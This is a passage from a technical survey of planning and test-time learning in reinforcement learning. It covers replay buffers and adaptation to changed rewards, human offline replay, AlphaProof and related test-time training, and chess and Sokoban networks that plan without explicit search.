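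4. With a small replay buffer, a neural network forgets its predictions for places the agent hasn't visited recently. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*.

Wan and colleagues demonstrated the first two with three simple planners that learned the original task about equally well. Only one adapted, and it used a one-step model and updated states chosen at random from the whole environment. A partial revision can be worse than none, because the other two planners mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing, while Sarsa kept going to T1 and collecting a reward of 1.

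The two-step and five-step models in the 2020 experiments have the second flaw. In those experiments, longer models sped up learning from scratch but made revision much slower. The first flaw mattered less, because van Seijen and colleagues measured regret in phase 3, when the agent could revisit other states and update them.

The last two failure modes appeared in PlaNet, which uses a learned model to plan each action, and DreamerV2, which trains its policy on imagined experience. Each agent controlled a two-jointed arm that could reach for either of two targets, and received only images as input. Both learned the original task, but neither adapted in phase 2. When DreamerV2 kept all its old experience in the buffer, it overestimated the new reward at T1. When the researchers emptied the buffer at the start of phase 2, it predicted that reward correctly but gave completely wrong predictions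 everywhere else. The version that kept its old experience also failed to recover in phase 3, even with much longer training.

### Stale values and stale models

These results show no advantage for planning at decision time over background planning. MuZero searches before every action, but its 50 simulations could look at most 50 steps ahead in these Mountain Car tests, and the goals were 80 to 120 steps from the test positions. Every line it searched from those positions therefore ended in a stored value estimate. Wan and colleagues point out that the saved search results on which this estimate is based do not change during phase 2 for states outside the zone around T1. They think this partly explains MuZero's poor result, but they did not test it. Reanalyse, which repeats searches from old observations, would refresh the saved results, but the recorded rewards would still include the old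 4s.

PlaNet failed too, although it has no value function to go out of date. Its reward model is also learned from past experience, so each new plan repeated the model's errors.

Background planning, by contrast, can revise an agent's behaviour everywhere if it updates the right states. Wan and colleagues showed this with a version of Dyna that uses linear functions instead of neural networks. The original version failed the test in Mountain Car. It planned from artificial states with one active feature each, whereas real states have several. When Wan and colleagues made it plan from a random sample of states the car had actually visited, it came close to the best return in phase 2, even with a lot of randomness added to the car's movements.

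The modified version avoids all four failures. It updates states far from T1, and its one-step model does not depend on a policy. The model learns from each new experience as it arrives, without a buffer of old rewards. Each feature covers only a small region, so learning about T1 hardly affects predictions elsewhere. But the modified version needs a large memory of visited states. States near T1 soon fill a small memory, and planning then no longer reaches the rest of the environment.

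When Wan and colleagues replaced the linear functions with neural networks and added a replay buffer, the agent struggled to adapt under every setting they tried. With longer training in phase 2, the model eventually forgot the reward at T2 altogether.

### Selective forgetting

The last two failure modes make buffer size hard to choose, because a large buffer keeps the wrong reward for T1 and a small one loses the right reward for T2. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, solved this problem by changing which experience the program deletes. Once enough stored entries are close to a new one, their buffer deletes the oldest of those, whereas an ordinary buffer deletes its oldest entry overall when it is full. A separate network, trained on random play at the start, estimates which states are close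 together. New experience at T1 then replaces the old rewards there, and the entries about T2 remain.

With this buffer, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a neural-network version of Dyna all adapted to the changed reward. In Mountain Car, it held about 30,000 entries, while the best ordinary buffer held 4.5 million.

DreamerV2's reward predictions show why the ordinary buffer fails. With a large buffer, DreamerV2 still predicted a reward of about 2.5 for T1 at the end of phase 2. If a prediction is roughly the average of the stored rewards, about half of the entries for T1 were still old. Since 2.5 is more than the 2 available at T2, the agent had no reason to change its target. The prediction would fall below 2 only once old entries made up less than a third of those for T1.

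In a small grid world, agents with large ordinary buffers came close to the best return early in phase 2, but then got worse. For a while, the buffer contained enough new rewards from T1 and still enough old experience from elsewhere. Continued training near T1 upset this balance.

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tested only changes in reward, in environments that random play could explore easily. In the arm task, the goal was about 25 actions away on average, and they caution that longer tasks may also require better planning.

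Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, divided the model as well as the stored experience. Their program groups states by reward, and in every run it found three groups: T1, T2 and everywhere else. Each group has its own reward predictor. When an unexpected reward appears, the program clears the stored experience for that group and retrains only that predictor. This worked much faster than local forgetting, including in harder versions with random rewards and slippery ground near T1. But LoCA suits the method unusually well because the change affects exactly one group, and a change that crossed group boundaries would be a harder test.

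Deleting most of the buffer can work when a change affects the whole environment. In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, Yang (2026) trained DreamerV3 to control a simulated walking robot, then doubled gravity or halved the strength of the motors. The program detects the change from a sudden rise in its prediction error, then cuts its buffer from about 150,000 steps to the latest 10,000 but keeps its networks.

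| Change | Average return, full buffer | Average return, old data deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | 256 | 459 |
| Motor strength halved | 173 | 467 |

These returns cover the period from 30,000 to 90,000 frames after the change. In these runs Yang triggered the deletion at the known moment of change, but the detector did about as well when he tested it on doubled gravity. When gravity rose by only half, deletion hurt performance because much of the old experience was still valid. The agent that kept its data recovered to a return of about 900, while the one that deleted it levelled off at about 716. In LoCA, nearly all of the old experience remains valid, so deleting everything fails there.

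### Offline replay in people

People can also revise an early choice after learning that a later reward has changed. They might do this by searching at the moment of choice, or through a process like Dyna, in which the brain replays past experience during rest and updates stored values. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (2017) shows in simulations that the two mechanisms lead to different predictions about timing. Dyna passes every revaluation test if it has enough time for replay beforehand, and otherwise behaves like a model-free agent.

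The same paper examines a third possibility, the *successor representation*. An agent that uses it stores how often it expects to visit each future state and multiplies these numbers by the current rewards to get values. Without replay, it can respond to a changed reward but not to a change that requires new expectations about its own behaviour. It would probably fail LoCA, because after phase 1 it would expect to end up at T1 from almost everywhere.

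In *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Otto and colleagues (2018) looked for signs of replay in brain scans of 24 people. Participants played a thief who chose between two rooms and then between two places to look for money. Later they visited only the rooms, with three 30-second rests. In half of the rounds, the amounts of money changed during this phase so that the other room became the better choice. Finally, participants chose between the rooms again, without feedback.

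The researchers used pictures of faces for one stage and scenes for the other, because the two produce recognizable patterns of brain activity. During the rests, they could therefore look for activity related to the first choice, although participants had not seen its picture since the first phase. People with more of this activity revised their choice more when the rewards had changed (a rank correlation of 0.54), but not when the rewards had stayed the same (−0.13). Signs of replay were strongest in the first rest, just after the biggest surprises. This resembles *prioritized sweeping*, a version of Dyna that first updates the states leading to a surprising result.

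A correlation in 24 people doesn't show that replay caused the revisions. Momennejad and colleagues also cite behavioural experiments in which changing people's rest periods affected how well they solved such problems, which is more direct evidence that rest matters.

Liu, Mattar and colleagues, in *Experience replay is associated with efficient nonlocal learning*, used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields quickly enough to show the order of replay. After people received a reward, their brains replayed other paths backwards, with about 160 milliseconds between states. This replay was associated with more efficient learning about those paths. However, *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* (2026) reproduces people's preferences in this experiment with a model of memory alone, so the result is consistent with a Dyna-like update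 but doesn't establish one.

Some revision may happen even earlier. *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* (2022) reports that after each outcome, people seem to use their knowledge of the task to work out what they should have done, and adjust the stored values of their options accordingly. The adjustment appeared in their ratings of the options but not in their choices. *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making* (Gershman, Markman and Otto) likewise discusses evidence that the habitual and model-based systems are intertwined and don't simply compete for control.

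*The roles of online and offline replay in planning* (Eldar, Lièvre and colleagues, 2020) seems at first to contradict Momennejad and colleagues. The study used MEG to record the brain activity of 40 people as they moved between eight pictures worth different amounts. Some trials allowed one move and others two, which often changed the best first move. The people who adapted best to this replayed their moves during the task, especially after surprising outcomes. Replay during rest was strongest in the least flexible people and favoured the routes they chose most often.

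*Challenges in replay detection by TDLM in post-encoding resting state* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such findings. Most evidence for replay comes from recordings of individual cells in animals, and few studies have made comparable recordings in humans.

If the finding is right, replay during rest may work out a policy in advance and store it. In one rest period, after learning that the rewards had changed but before acting on the new ones, people replayed moves they would later choose, so they seem to have revised their plans offline. Eldar and colleagues suggest that this is enough for a revaluation experiment, where the rewards change once and several minutes pass before the test. A single stored policy is much less useful when the best move changes every few trials.

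## Policy gradient search and AlphaProof: learning for one problem only

An agent can also adapt its weights to a single game, theorem or maze, then restore its earlier weights before the next one. The adaptation helps with the current problem and can't cause errors on later ones.

### Dyna-2's two memories

The original Dyna trains one value function on both real and simulated experience. Silver, Sutton and Müller (2008), in *Sample-Based Learning and Search with Permanent and Transient Memories*, divided that function in two. Their design, Dyna-2, has a permanent memory that learns from real experience and a transient memory that learns from simulated games starting at the current position. The value of a move is the sum of the two:

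Q̄(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ + φ̄(s, a) · θ̄

Here φ and φ̄ list features of the position, θ holds the permanent weights, and θ̄ holds the transient weights, which the program resets to zero at the start of every game.

In their 9 × 9 Go program, the features were nearly a million small patterns of stones, up to 3 × 3 points, of which about 200 occur in any one position. One is the "empty triangle", a shape that is usually bad but is occasionally the right move. Suppose its permanent weight is −0.5 and the other features cancel out. The program converts the total x into a chance of winning with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which gives 38%. If simulations from the current position raise the transient weight to +0.8, the total becomes 0.3 and the estimate rises to 57%. In the next game the estimate is 38% again, which is a better guess for most positions.

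Patterns this small can't capture most Go tactics, but they can still be useful for the positions that might soon arise. With the permanent memory alone, the program won 5% of its games against GnuGo, a standard benchmark opponent. With the same patterns in the transient memory alone, it did slightly better than UCT, a widely used form of tree search, and with both memories it did significantly better.

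The transient memory also generalizes during the search. Once the program has learned from simulations that Black must answer a threat to cut two groups apart, it applies this wherever the same local pattern appears. UCT treats every position separately, so it has to find the answer again in each.

### A temporary policy for Hex

Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Gradient Search*, applied a similar idea to a deep network. They wanted a search method for problems where the same position rarely comes up twice, because of chance events or a very large number of possible actions. A search tree helps little with such problems because its averages become reliable only after repeated visits.

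At the start of each game, the program copies its permanent policy network. Before each move, it runs simulations that train the copy:

1. It chooses the first move with AlphaGo Zero's selection formula, using the permanent policy as the prior.
2. It draws later moves from the temporary policy, until the sequence differs from all earlier simulations.
3. The permanent value network rates the final position as V, between −1 and 1.
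4. The program updates the temporary weights: θ ← θ + αV Σ ∇ log π(a|s), summed over the moves of the simulation, where α is the step size.

The last step is a REINFORCE update, which makes moves that led to good results more likely. Later simulations therefore explore better lines of play, as they do in tree search, but the improvement is stored in the network's weights.

The program trains only the network's final layers for choosing moves, which cuts the computation for updates by a factor of more than 100. It also played better this way than when it trained all the weights, perhaps because a few hundred simulations are too little data for a large network.

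Anthony and colleagues compared three kinds of search in Hex, each with 800 simulations per move. The table gives each search's gain in Elo points over the same network without search. Each row is a separate tournament with its own Elo scale.

| Network | Search with a fixed policy | Policy gradient search | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 board, early in training | 335 | 466 | 481 |
| 9 × 9 board, end of training | 125 | 166 | 171 |
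| 13 × 13 board | 161 | 239 | 269 |

Averaged over six networks, policy gradient search was about 65 points stronger than search with a fixed policy and about 20 points weaker than tree search. Hex suits tree search well, so this is a demanding comparison. Policy gradient search should have the advantage on problems with chance events, which Anthony and colleagues left to future work.

The temporary weights disappear after the game, but a permanent network can learn from the searches they guided. Anthony and colleagues also used policy gradient search as the expert in expert iteration, training the permanent network on visit shares and game results, as in AlphaZero. With 800 simulations per move, the program beat MoHex 2.0, the strongest open-source Hex program, by 375 games to 273 on a 9 × 9 board. A program trained in the same way, but with a fixed policy during search, lost by 540 to 108.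 Small differences between the searches had compounded over many rounds of training.

In the 2017 Hex experiments, REINFORCE learned more slowly than expert iteration when it trained a single policy for all games. In policy gradient search, the same rule worked well for adapting to one game, and expert iteration trained the permanent network on the results.

### AlphaProof's practice theorems

AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving theorems, adapts to a single problem on a far larger scale. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every step. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes it as inspired by AlphaZero. AlphaProof first learns to find proofs by practising on millions of problems that software has translated into Lean.

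This general training isn't enough for the hardest problems, and more practice on such a problem may not help. Lean either accepts or rejects a proof, so a program that never finds one gets no reward to learn from. AlphaProof's *test-time reinforcement learning* generates millions of variants of the problem and trains the program on them. Some are easier, so the program can prove them and learn from the proofs before it solves the original.

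Rute (2024), summarizing an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli, gives examples of such variants. The program might try to prove a statement only for even numbers, only for rational numbers, or only for numbers below some limit. A proof of a special case may not extend to the general statement, but it can teach the network which steps tend to work.

Training on variants can make the network much more likely to find a proof. Suppose a proof needs ten particular steps in a row and the network gives each a probability of 5%. Without search, it would write the whole proof about once in ten trillion attempts. If training raises each probability to 50%, it would succeed about once in a thousand. Search improves the odds in both cases, but much less of it is needed in the second.

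At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the competition. Another system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Google DeepMind (2024) announced the combined result in July as equal to a silver medal, though the computation took days and human contestants have hours. The full method appeared in *Nature* in November 2025.

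The program also had help with problems that ask for an answer as well as a proof, such as "find all functions with this property". According to a passage of the paper quoted in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025), the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro generated hundreds of candidate answers for these problems, and these always included the correct answer.

AI mathematics has since moved from competitions to open research problems. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. The system can use AlphaProof as a tool, which takes about 27.5 hours of computing on Google's AI chips per problem. But a simpler version, in which a language model writes proofs and corrects them using Lean's error messages,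 also solved all nine, though it cost more on the hardest ones. AlphaProof's tree search alone solved none. That test did not include training on variants, so it shows the limits of the search and not of test-time learning.

The simpler version learns about a problem without changing any weights. After each failed round, the language model records what it has learned as a comment in the unfinished proof, and the next round starts from that commented proof. These comments serve the same purpose as Dyna-2's transient memory.

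### Does changing the weights help?

In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) tested whether training adds much when a program can already keep its progress in written notes and earlier attempts. Their method, TTT-Discover, trains a language model on one scientific or engineering problem. In each of 50 training steps, the model writes 512 solutions and the program scores them. A run costs about $500.

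The program needs only one excellent solution, so its training maximizes log E[e^(βR)] instead of the average score. Here R is the score, and a larger β puts more emphasis on the best attempts. Suppose three attempts score 1, 2 and 3. Ordinary training, which compares each score with the average, would push their probabilities in the proportions −1, 0 and +1. With β = 2, the pushes are −0.95, −0.65 and +1.60, so the middle attempt also becomes less likely. A model trained this way may do badly on average, but that doesn't matter if nobody uses it again.

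One task was to write fast code for a calculation used in predicting protein structures. The program could start each attempt from scratch or from an earlier solution, which it picked with a version of AlphaZero's selection formula. The table gives the running time, in microseconds, of the best code found. The best human entry took 1,371 microseconds.

| | Frozen weights | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|
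| Every attempt from scratch | 5,352 | 5,274 |
| Attempts build on earlier solutions | 2,061 | 1,203 |

Reusing solutions helped more than training, which barely helped without it. When the program reused solutions, training cut the time by another 42%, and only the combination beat the best human entry. The comparison covers a single task, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that further tuning might improve the weaker versions.

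TTT-Discover also improved the best known bound on a problem Erdős posed in 1955, from 0.380924 to 0.380876, but it did not set a record on every task. It needs a score that rises gradually as solutions improve, so it does not yet handle problems with only a right or wrong outcome, the kind for which AlphaProof generates variants.

Harmonic's theorem prover Aristotle, which solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO, gets its easier problems in another way. A language model drafts an informal proof and divides it into lemmas, smaller statements that together imply the theorem. The program then tries to prove the lemmas and the theorem. If the theorem remains unproved, the program retrains on records of these searches and tries again (Harmonic Team, 2025, *Aristotle*). Retraining let it solve difficult problems that the original model could not solve with the same amount of search. It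 was especially useful for unfamiliar definitions, because the model could learn from its first attempts how to combine the few basic facts available.

### Resetting and keeping

The case for resetting is strongest when the next problem contradicts the last. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte, 2026) studies Dreamer-type agents that search for coloured objects in randomly generated mazes. These agents' weights are ordinarily frozen during use, so they have to remember the current maze through the network's temporary internal activity. Burchi and colleagues instead let the agent keep training its world model and policy while it explores, then restore the original weights before the next maze, where a memory of the old layout would be wrong.

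In the largest mazes, this extra training raised the best agent's score from 42.0 to 54.1, compared with 67.7 for a human player. The benefit grew as the agent saw more of the maze, and after 4,000 steps the agent was collecting 53.7% more reward per step than it did without the training. The agent gained almost nothing in small mazes, where it already did nearly as well as possible.

Temporary training can also go wrong within a single maze. Burchi and colleagues compared several sources of training data for three agents in simpler, two-dimensional mazes. The scores below are for the largest maze.

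| Training data during the maze | DreamerV3 | TWISTER | R2I |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (frozen weights) | 46.2 | 72.0 | 171.6 |
| Old data only | 47.0 | 69.2 | 171.7 |
| New data only | 117.6 | 167.6 | 218.8 |
| Half old, half new | 185.0 | 240.1 | 244.3 |

Training on old data used as much computation but had almost no effect, so the gains come from what the agent learns about the current maze. When trained only on new data, the agent sometimes overfitted to the first few things it saw and settled on a poor policy. Mixing in old data made this less of a problem. Resetting stops such errors from affecting the next maze, but does not prevent them.

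That protection matters more when a program can't check its own labels. In TTRL, a language-model method separate from AlphaProof's, the model answers each question several times and the program rewards the answers that agree with the majority. If the most common answer is wrong, training makes it even more common. *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (2026) describes a successor, ECHO, that tries to reduce this early bias. TTRL trains on a whole set of questions, so an error learned from one can affect the others. Lean prevents this particular kind of error by rejecting false proofs.

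After a reset, the program must learn the same things again if it meets the same problem. With this training, one run through the largest three-dimensional maze takes the best agent about 40 minutes, and a second visit to the same maze would take just as long. Burchi and colleagues warn that the computation required may become prohibitive in tasks that need many more steps. Resetting loses less when the result is a proof or a piece of code, because people can keep the solution and use it without the weights that produced it. TTT-Discover timed its code on only one type of chip during training, yet the best result also beat the human entries on three others.

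But a solution doesn't contain everything the network learned while looking for it. Yuksekgonul and colleagues cite an experiment in which reinforcement learning on one mathematics problem also improved a model's answers to other problems from the same collection. Restoring the old weights would discard that general improvement along with whatever was specific to that problem.

Policy gradient search discards the temporary weights but uses the search results to train the permanent network. Theorem provers could do the same with the proofs they find during test-time training. Aristotle's main training already uses proofs found by search, after filtering out trivial ones. Lean verifies that the proofs are correct, but they may be an unbalanced sample, in which millions of variants of one theorem crowd out other mathematics.

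## Chess networks that play without searching

Policy gradient search and AlphaProof adapt their weights to help a search. A more ambitious aim is to store enough of a search in the weights that the program no longer needs one. AlphaGo Zero's network was far weaker without search, but DeepMind had designed it to guide a search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained chess networks specifically to play without search.

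### Stockfish as the teacher

The networks were trained on evaluations by Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that searches many moves ahead. Ruoss and colleagues collected about 530 million different positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess. For each legal move in each position, Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds estimating the player's chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion labels and would have taken 24 years without parallel computing. The labels don't include the lines of play that Stockfish examined.

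Ruoss and colleagues compared three things a network could learn to predict:

- The value of a position. To choose a move, the program works out the position after each legal move and picks the one that is worst for the opponent.
- The value of a move. The program rates every legal move and plays the one with the highest value.
- Stockfish's preferred move. The program plays the network's most probable move after a single pass.

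The first method looks one move ahead using the exact rules, so it isn't entirely free of search.

With labels from the same one million games, small networks that predicted move values were the strongest. They also had more labels, because a position has only one value but about 30 legal moves, each with its own value. When all three methods had the same number of labels, the two value-based networks were about equally strong, and both were about 250 Elo points stronger than the network that predicted Stockfish's move. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that labels covering every move would close most of this gap. In Hex, visit shares likewise made better labels than chosen moves.

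They then trained three larger-scale networks to predict move values from the full dataset. The table compares them with AlphaZero and with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's method. A puzzle counts as solved only if the complete sequence of moves is correct.

| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Network with 9 million parameters | 2,025 | 88.9% |
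| Network with 136 million parameters | 2,259 | 94.5% |
| Network with 270 million parameters | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy network only | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network only | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, as used for the labels | 2,711 | 99.8% |

The largest network solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero did with search. In blitz games against humans on Lichess it reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level. But in the tournament it was rated 412 points below its teacher, Stockfish, which gives it an expected score of about 9% against Stockfish.

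Better labels might not have helped much. When Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish ten times as long per move, a small network trained on the resulting labels solved no more puzzles. Adding layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed helped only up to about 16 layers.

A better design did help. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) built a network around the geometry of the chessboard and trained it on the results of Leela's searches. On a scale that sets the 270-million-parameter network's rating at 2,299, the new network reached 2,374 with a single pass per move, using less than a fiftieth of the larger network's computation. Evaluating the position after every legal move raised its rating to 2,466. Its stored knowledge also improved play with search, making the full Leela engine more than 100 points stronger.

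### New positions and unfamiliar boards

The networks can't have memorized most of the positions they faced. Only 14.7% of positions in a test set of new games had appeared in the training data, mostly from the opening, as had 1.33% of the puzzle positions. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that a transformer can learn an approximation of Stockfish's search-based evaluation. The networks' success on new positions rules out a simple lookup table, but it could also come from a large collection of general rules of thumb.

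The 9-million-parameter network's rating against bots fell from 2,054 in standard chess to 1,539 in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the starting positions of the back-rank pieces.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested generalization more systematically and found that the rules of movement carried over to unfamiliar positions much better than good strategy did. They trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict Stockfish's preferred move, after removing from the training data every position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game. On such positions, which can arise when pawns promote, the network made legal moves 97.2% of the time but chose Stockfish's top move 30.5% of the time, compared with 56.3% on ordinary positions. On artificial boards with up to 15 knights,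 90.2% of its moves were legal and 2.0% matched Stockfish's choice.

In Fischer random chess, the network built by Mészáros and colleagues dropped from third to fifth place in a six-player tournament against weakened versions of Stockfish, but its Lichess rating was about the same as in standard chess. They suggest that human opponents also rely on memorized openings and patterns, so the unfamiliar start handicaps both sides, whereas Stockfish can search as usual.

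### Draws, unfinished wins and blunders

Some of the failures occur because Ruoss and colleagues' networks receive only the current position, not because they don't search. A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the networks can't detect whether a position has occurred before. The researchers added a rule that values a move at 50% if it would complete a repetition. The program still can't detect several moves ahead that an opponent will be able to force a repetition.

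The networks also sometimes failed to finish games they were winning. Stockfish's labels give every forced checkmate a value of 100%, whether it takes three moves or ten. The training divides values into 128 bins, and under the formula that Ruoss and colleagues used, any advantage of more than about 13 pawns also falls into the top bin. In one game, the smallest network could force mate in three moves but chose a move that led to mate in five. That would still win, but the network keeps no record of its plan from one turn to the next, so it may keep switching between winning plans until it makes a mistake or the game is drawn.

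Ruoss and colleagues attribute this problem to missing history, since a program that remembered its plan could stick to it. A search could also solve it by finding the shortest mate at each turn, as could a network trained on the number of moves to mate. The researchers used Stockfish when the five best moves all had values above 99%, so the program's Lichess results include a little search in won positions.

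Tactical blunders are the clearest sign of missing search. Strong players who reviewed the games found that most losses to other programs resulted from a single blunder in the game. In one game, the network captured a pawn with its bishop and lost the bishop to a simple pawn move that a search only a few moves deep would have found. Such mistakes may partly explain why the largest network's rating was about 600 points lower against bots than against humans, but the two groups rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable.

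### Look-ahead inside Leela's network

A network that does no explicit search might still work out future moves internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for this in a 15-layer Leela policy network trained on the searches of an earlier Leela network. The policy network has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it computes about each one.

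Jenner and colleagues selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a much weaker one did not. In each puzzle, the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. The researchers found three kinds of evidence that the network computes the player's second move before choosing the first.

The first came from *activation patching*. The researchers made a small change to the position that spoiled the solution, ran the network on it, and copied the activations for one square into a run on the original position. If the square matters, the network becomes less likely to choose the right move. In layer 10, patching the destination of the follow-up move reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential square in each puzzle, other than that one, the changed square and the destination of the first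 move, had an average effect of 0.55.

They also found a component that carries information from the follow-up move's destination square to the first move's destination square. Blocking this one connection lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Blocking the component's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

Finally, they trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads information from a network's activations. It identified the follow-up move's destination with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights, so the probe was not computing the answer by itself.

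These experiments show that the network uses information about a future move, but not that it searches in the usual sense. Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play per puzzle and did not test whether the network compares alternatives. They also chose puzzles where look-ahead was especially likely. In 83% of these puzzles, the opponent's reply went to the same square as the player's first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest.

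Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found some evidence that a chess network compares alternative lines of play. He used positions in which the network gave two lines about equal probability. Disrupting its activations for the follow-up move in one line often made it favour the other. He also found faint traces of moves as far as the seventh in a sequence, counting both players' moves. But the mechanisms depended heavily on the pattern of captures and on whether the line ended in checkmate, so Cruz could not determine whether the network was planning or using sophisticated pattern matching.

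Even if this network is planning, it always has the same 15 layers in which to find a move, whereas a tree search can run longer on a hard position.

### Correct moves that the network drops

A network can find a good line internally and still not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move that the same Leela network would choose after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some intermediate layer, but the network finally chose another. Jenner and colleagues' tests showed that look-ahead was still working in these "forgotten" puzzles. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced the solution with a quiet move.

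The training labels probably didn't cause these errors, because when Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the positions, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. They think the network had learned a preference for safe play that suits most positions and applied it to rare ones where it was wrong. When they altered the activations to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on the network's choice of move, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles in their main set. But in a broader set, the same change also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Part of the gain may therefore come from more aggressive play in general, which tends to work in puzzles, rather than from restoring solutions the network had already found.

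In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value output was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move the network chose. In those puzzles, looking one move ahead and comparing the two values would have been enough to prefer the correct move.

### A Sokoban agent's internal plans

Leela's network learned from search results, but a network can also learn to plan without copying a search. The agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* learned Sokoban purely from trial and error, without an explicit model. Its network is recurrent (it carries activations from one step to the next) and performs three rounds of computation before each action.

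The researchers trained probes on the activations to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. Together, the predictions traced connected routes for the agent and the boxes. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes replaced a blocked route.

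To test whether the agent followed these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a longer one. They changed the agent's activations to mark the short route as unused and the first step of the longer route as planned. The agent took the longer route and solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they changed, compared with about 30% for random changes of similar size. Making the agent push a box along a longer route worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes.

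The agent's plans also improved when it had more time to compute. When the researchers made it stand still for the first five steps, giving it 15 extra rounds of computation, the routes in its activations predicted its later actions steadily better. A fixed set of stored answers would not improve this way.

The study defines planning as forming plans, evaluating their predicted consequences and acting on them, without requiring an explicit model. The interventions show that the plans affect behaviour. The evidence is weakest for evaluation, where it comes mainly from examples of the agent abandoning bad routes.

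Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explain how such a revision can happen. They partly reverse-engineered a similar Sokoban network and found weights that encode how each action changes a position, which amounts to part of a learned model. These weights extend routes step by step through the activations. When a route meets an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so another route can take over.

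### Stored conclusions and stored procedures

The distilled policy at the maze fork stored the conclusion that it should go right. The Sokoban network's weights instead contain a procedure for working out routes. Its plan for a particular level exists only in its activations and is useful only until the level ends. Leela's network starts again from the board at every turn, so the line it computes lasts for a single move.

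This complicates the distinction between planning that leaves no trace and planning that training makes permanent. Training can store a method of planning in a network's weights, which the network then uses to form a new plan at every move, without running a search algorithm or keeping the plan afterward.

A stored procedure can respond to changes that appear in its input, as the Sokoban agent did when it adapted its plans to walls appearing or disappearing. But if the goal changes and the input doesn't show it, the procedure will keep planning for the old goal. The goal changed in this way when Mészáros and colleagues' network played Horde, a chess variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black must capture everything. The network won 76 of 250 games as Black, probably partly because captures are often good in ordinary chess too, but it finished last in the tournament. The unfamiliar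 boards may have hurt its play as much as the new goal did.

A single network can also contain both conclusions and procedures, and they can conflict. In the forgotten puzzles, Leela's general preference for safe moves seems to override a line the network has computed for the current position. With enough explicit search, the full engine still finds the correct move, but it needs more search than it would if it took its policy from the second-to-last layer. The distilled preference at the maze fork similarly delayed the discovery that the rewards had changed.

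## Language models trained on the results of search

The planners described so far choose a move or the movement of a joint. A language model chooses the next piece of a text, and may write thousands of pieces before it reaches an answer. The same loop of search and training works for language models, but because they write down their reasoning, a training label can include the reasons for a decision as well as the decision.

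### Reasoning steps as moves

In most of the methods that Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a state is the problem plus the reasoning written so far. An action adds the next step, often a sentence or two, to that text. The state that results from each action is therefore fully predictable, as in Go. The hard part is judging whether an unfinished solution is any good.

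Some programs score only finished solutions, by comparing the answer with a known one or running the code on tests. Others train a *process reward model* to score unfinished reasoning. A third group uses the language model itself to score its own work. Some systems add several of these scores using fixed weights. For mathematics, the survey gives typical settings of 16 to 128 simulations and 8 to 20 steps, compared with AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 simulations.

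The program can then use only the final answer, the whole written solution (the *trace*), or the scores of individual steps as a training target. The step scores can train a better judge. A trace contains much more than the visit counts that AlphaGo Zero stores, including abandoned ideas.

### Search for one answer and search for training data

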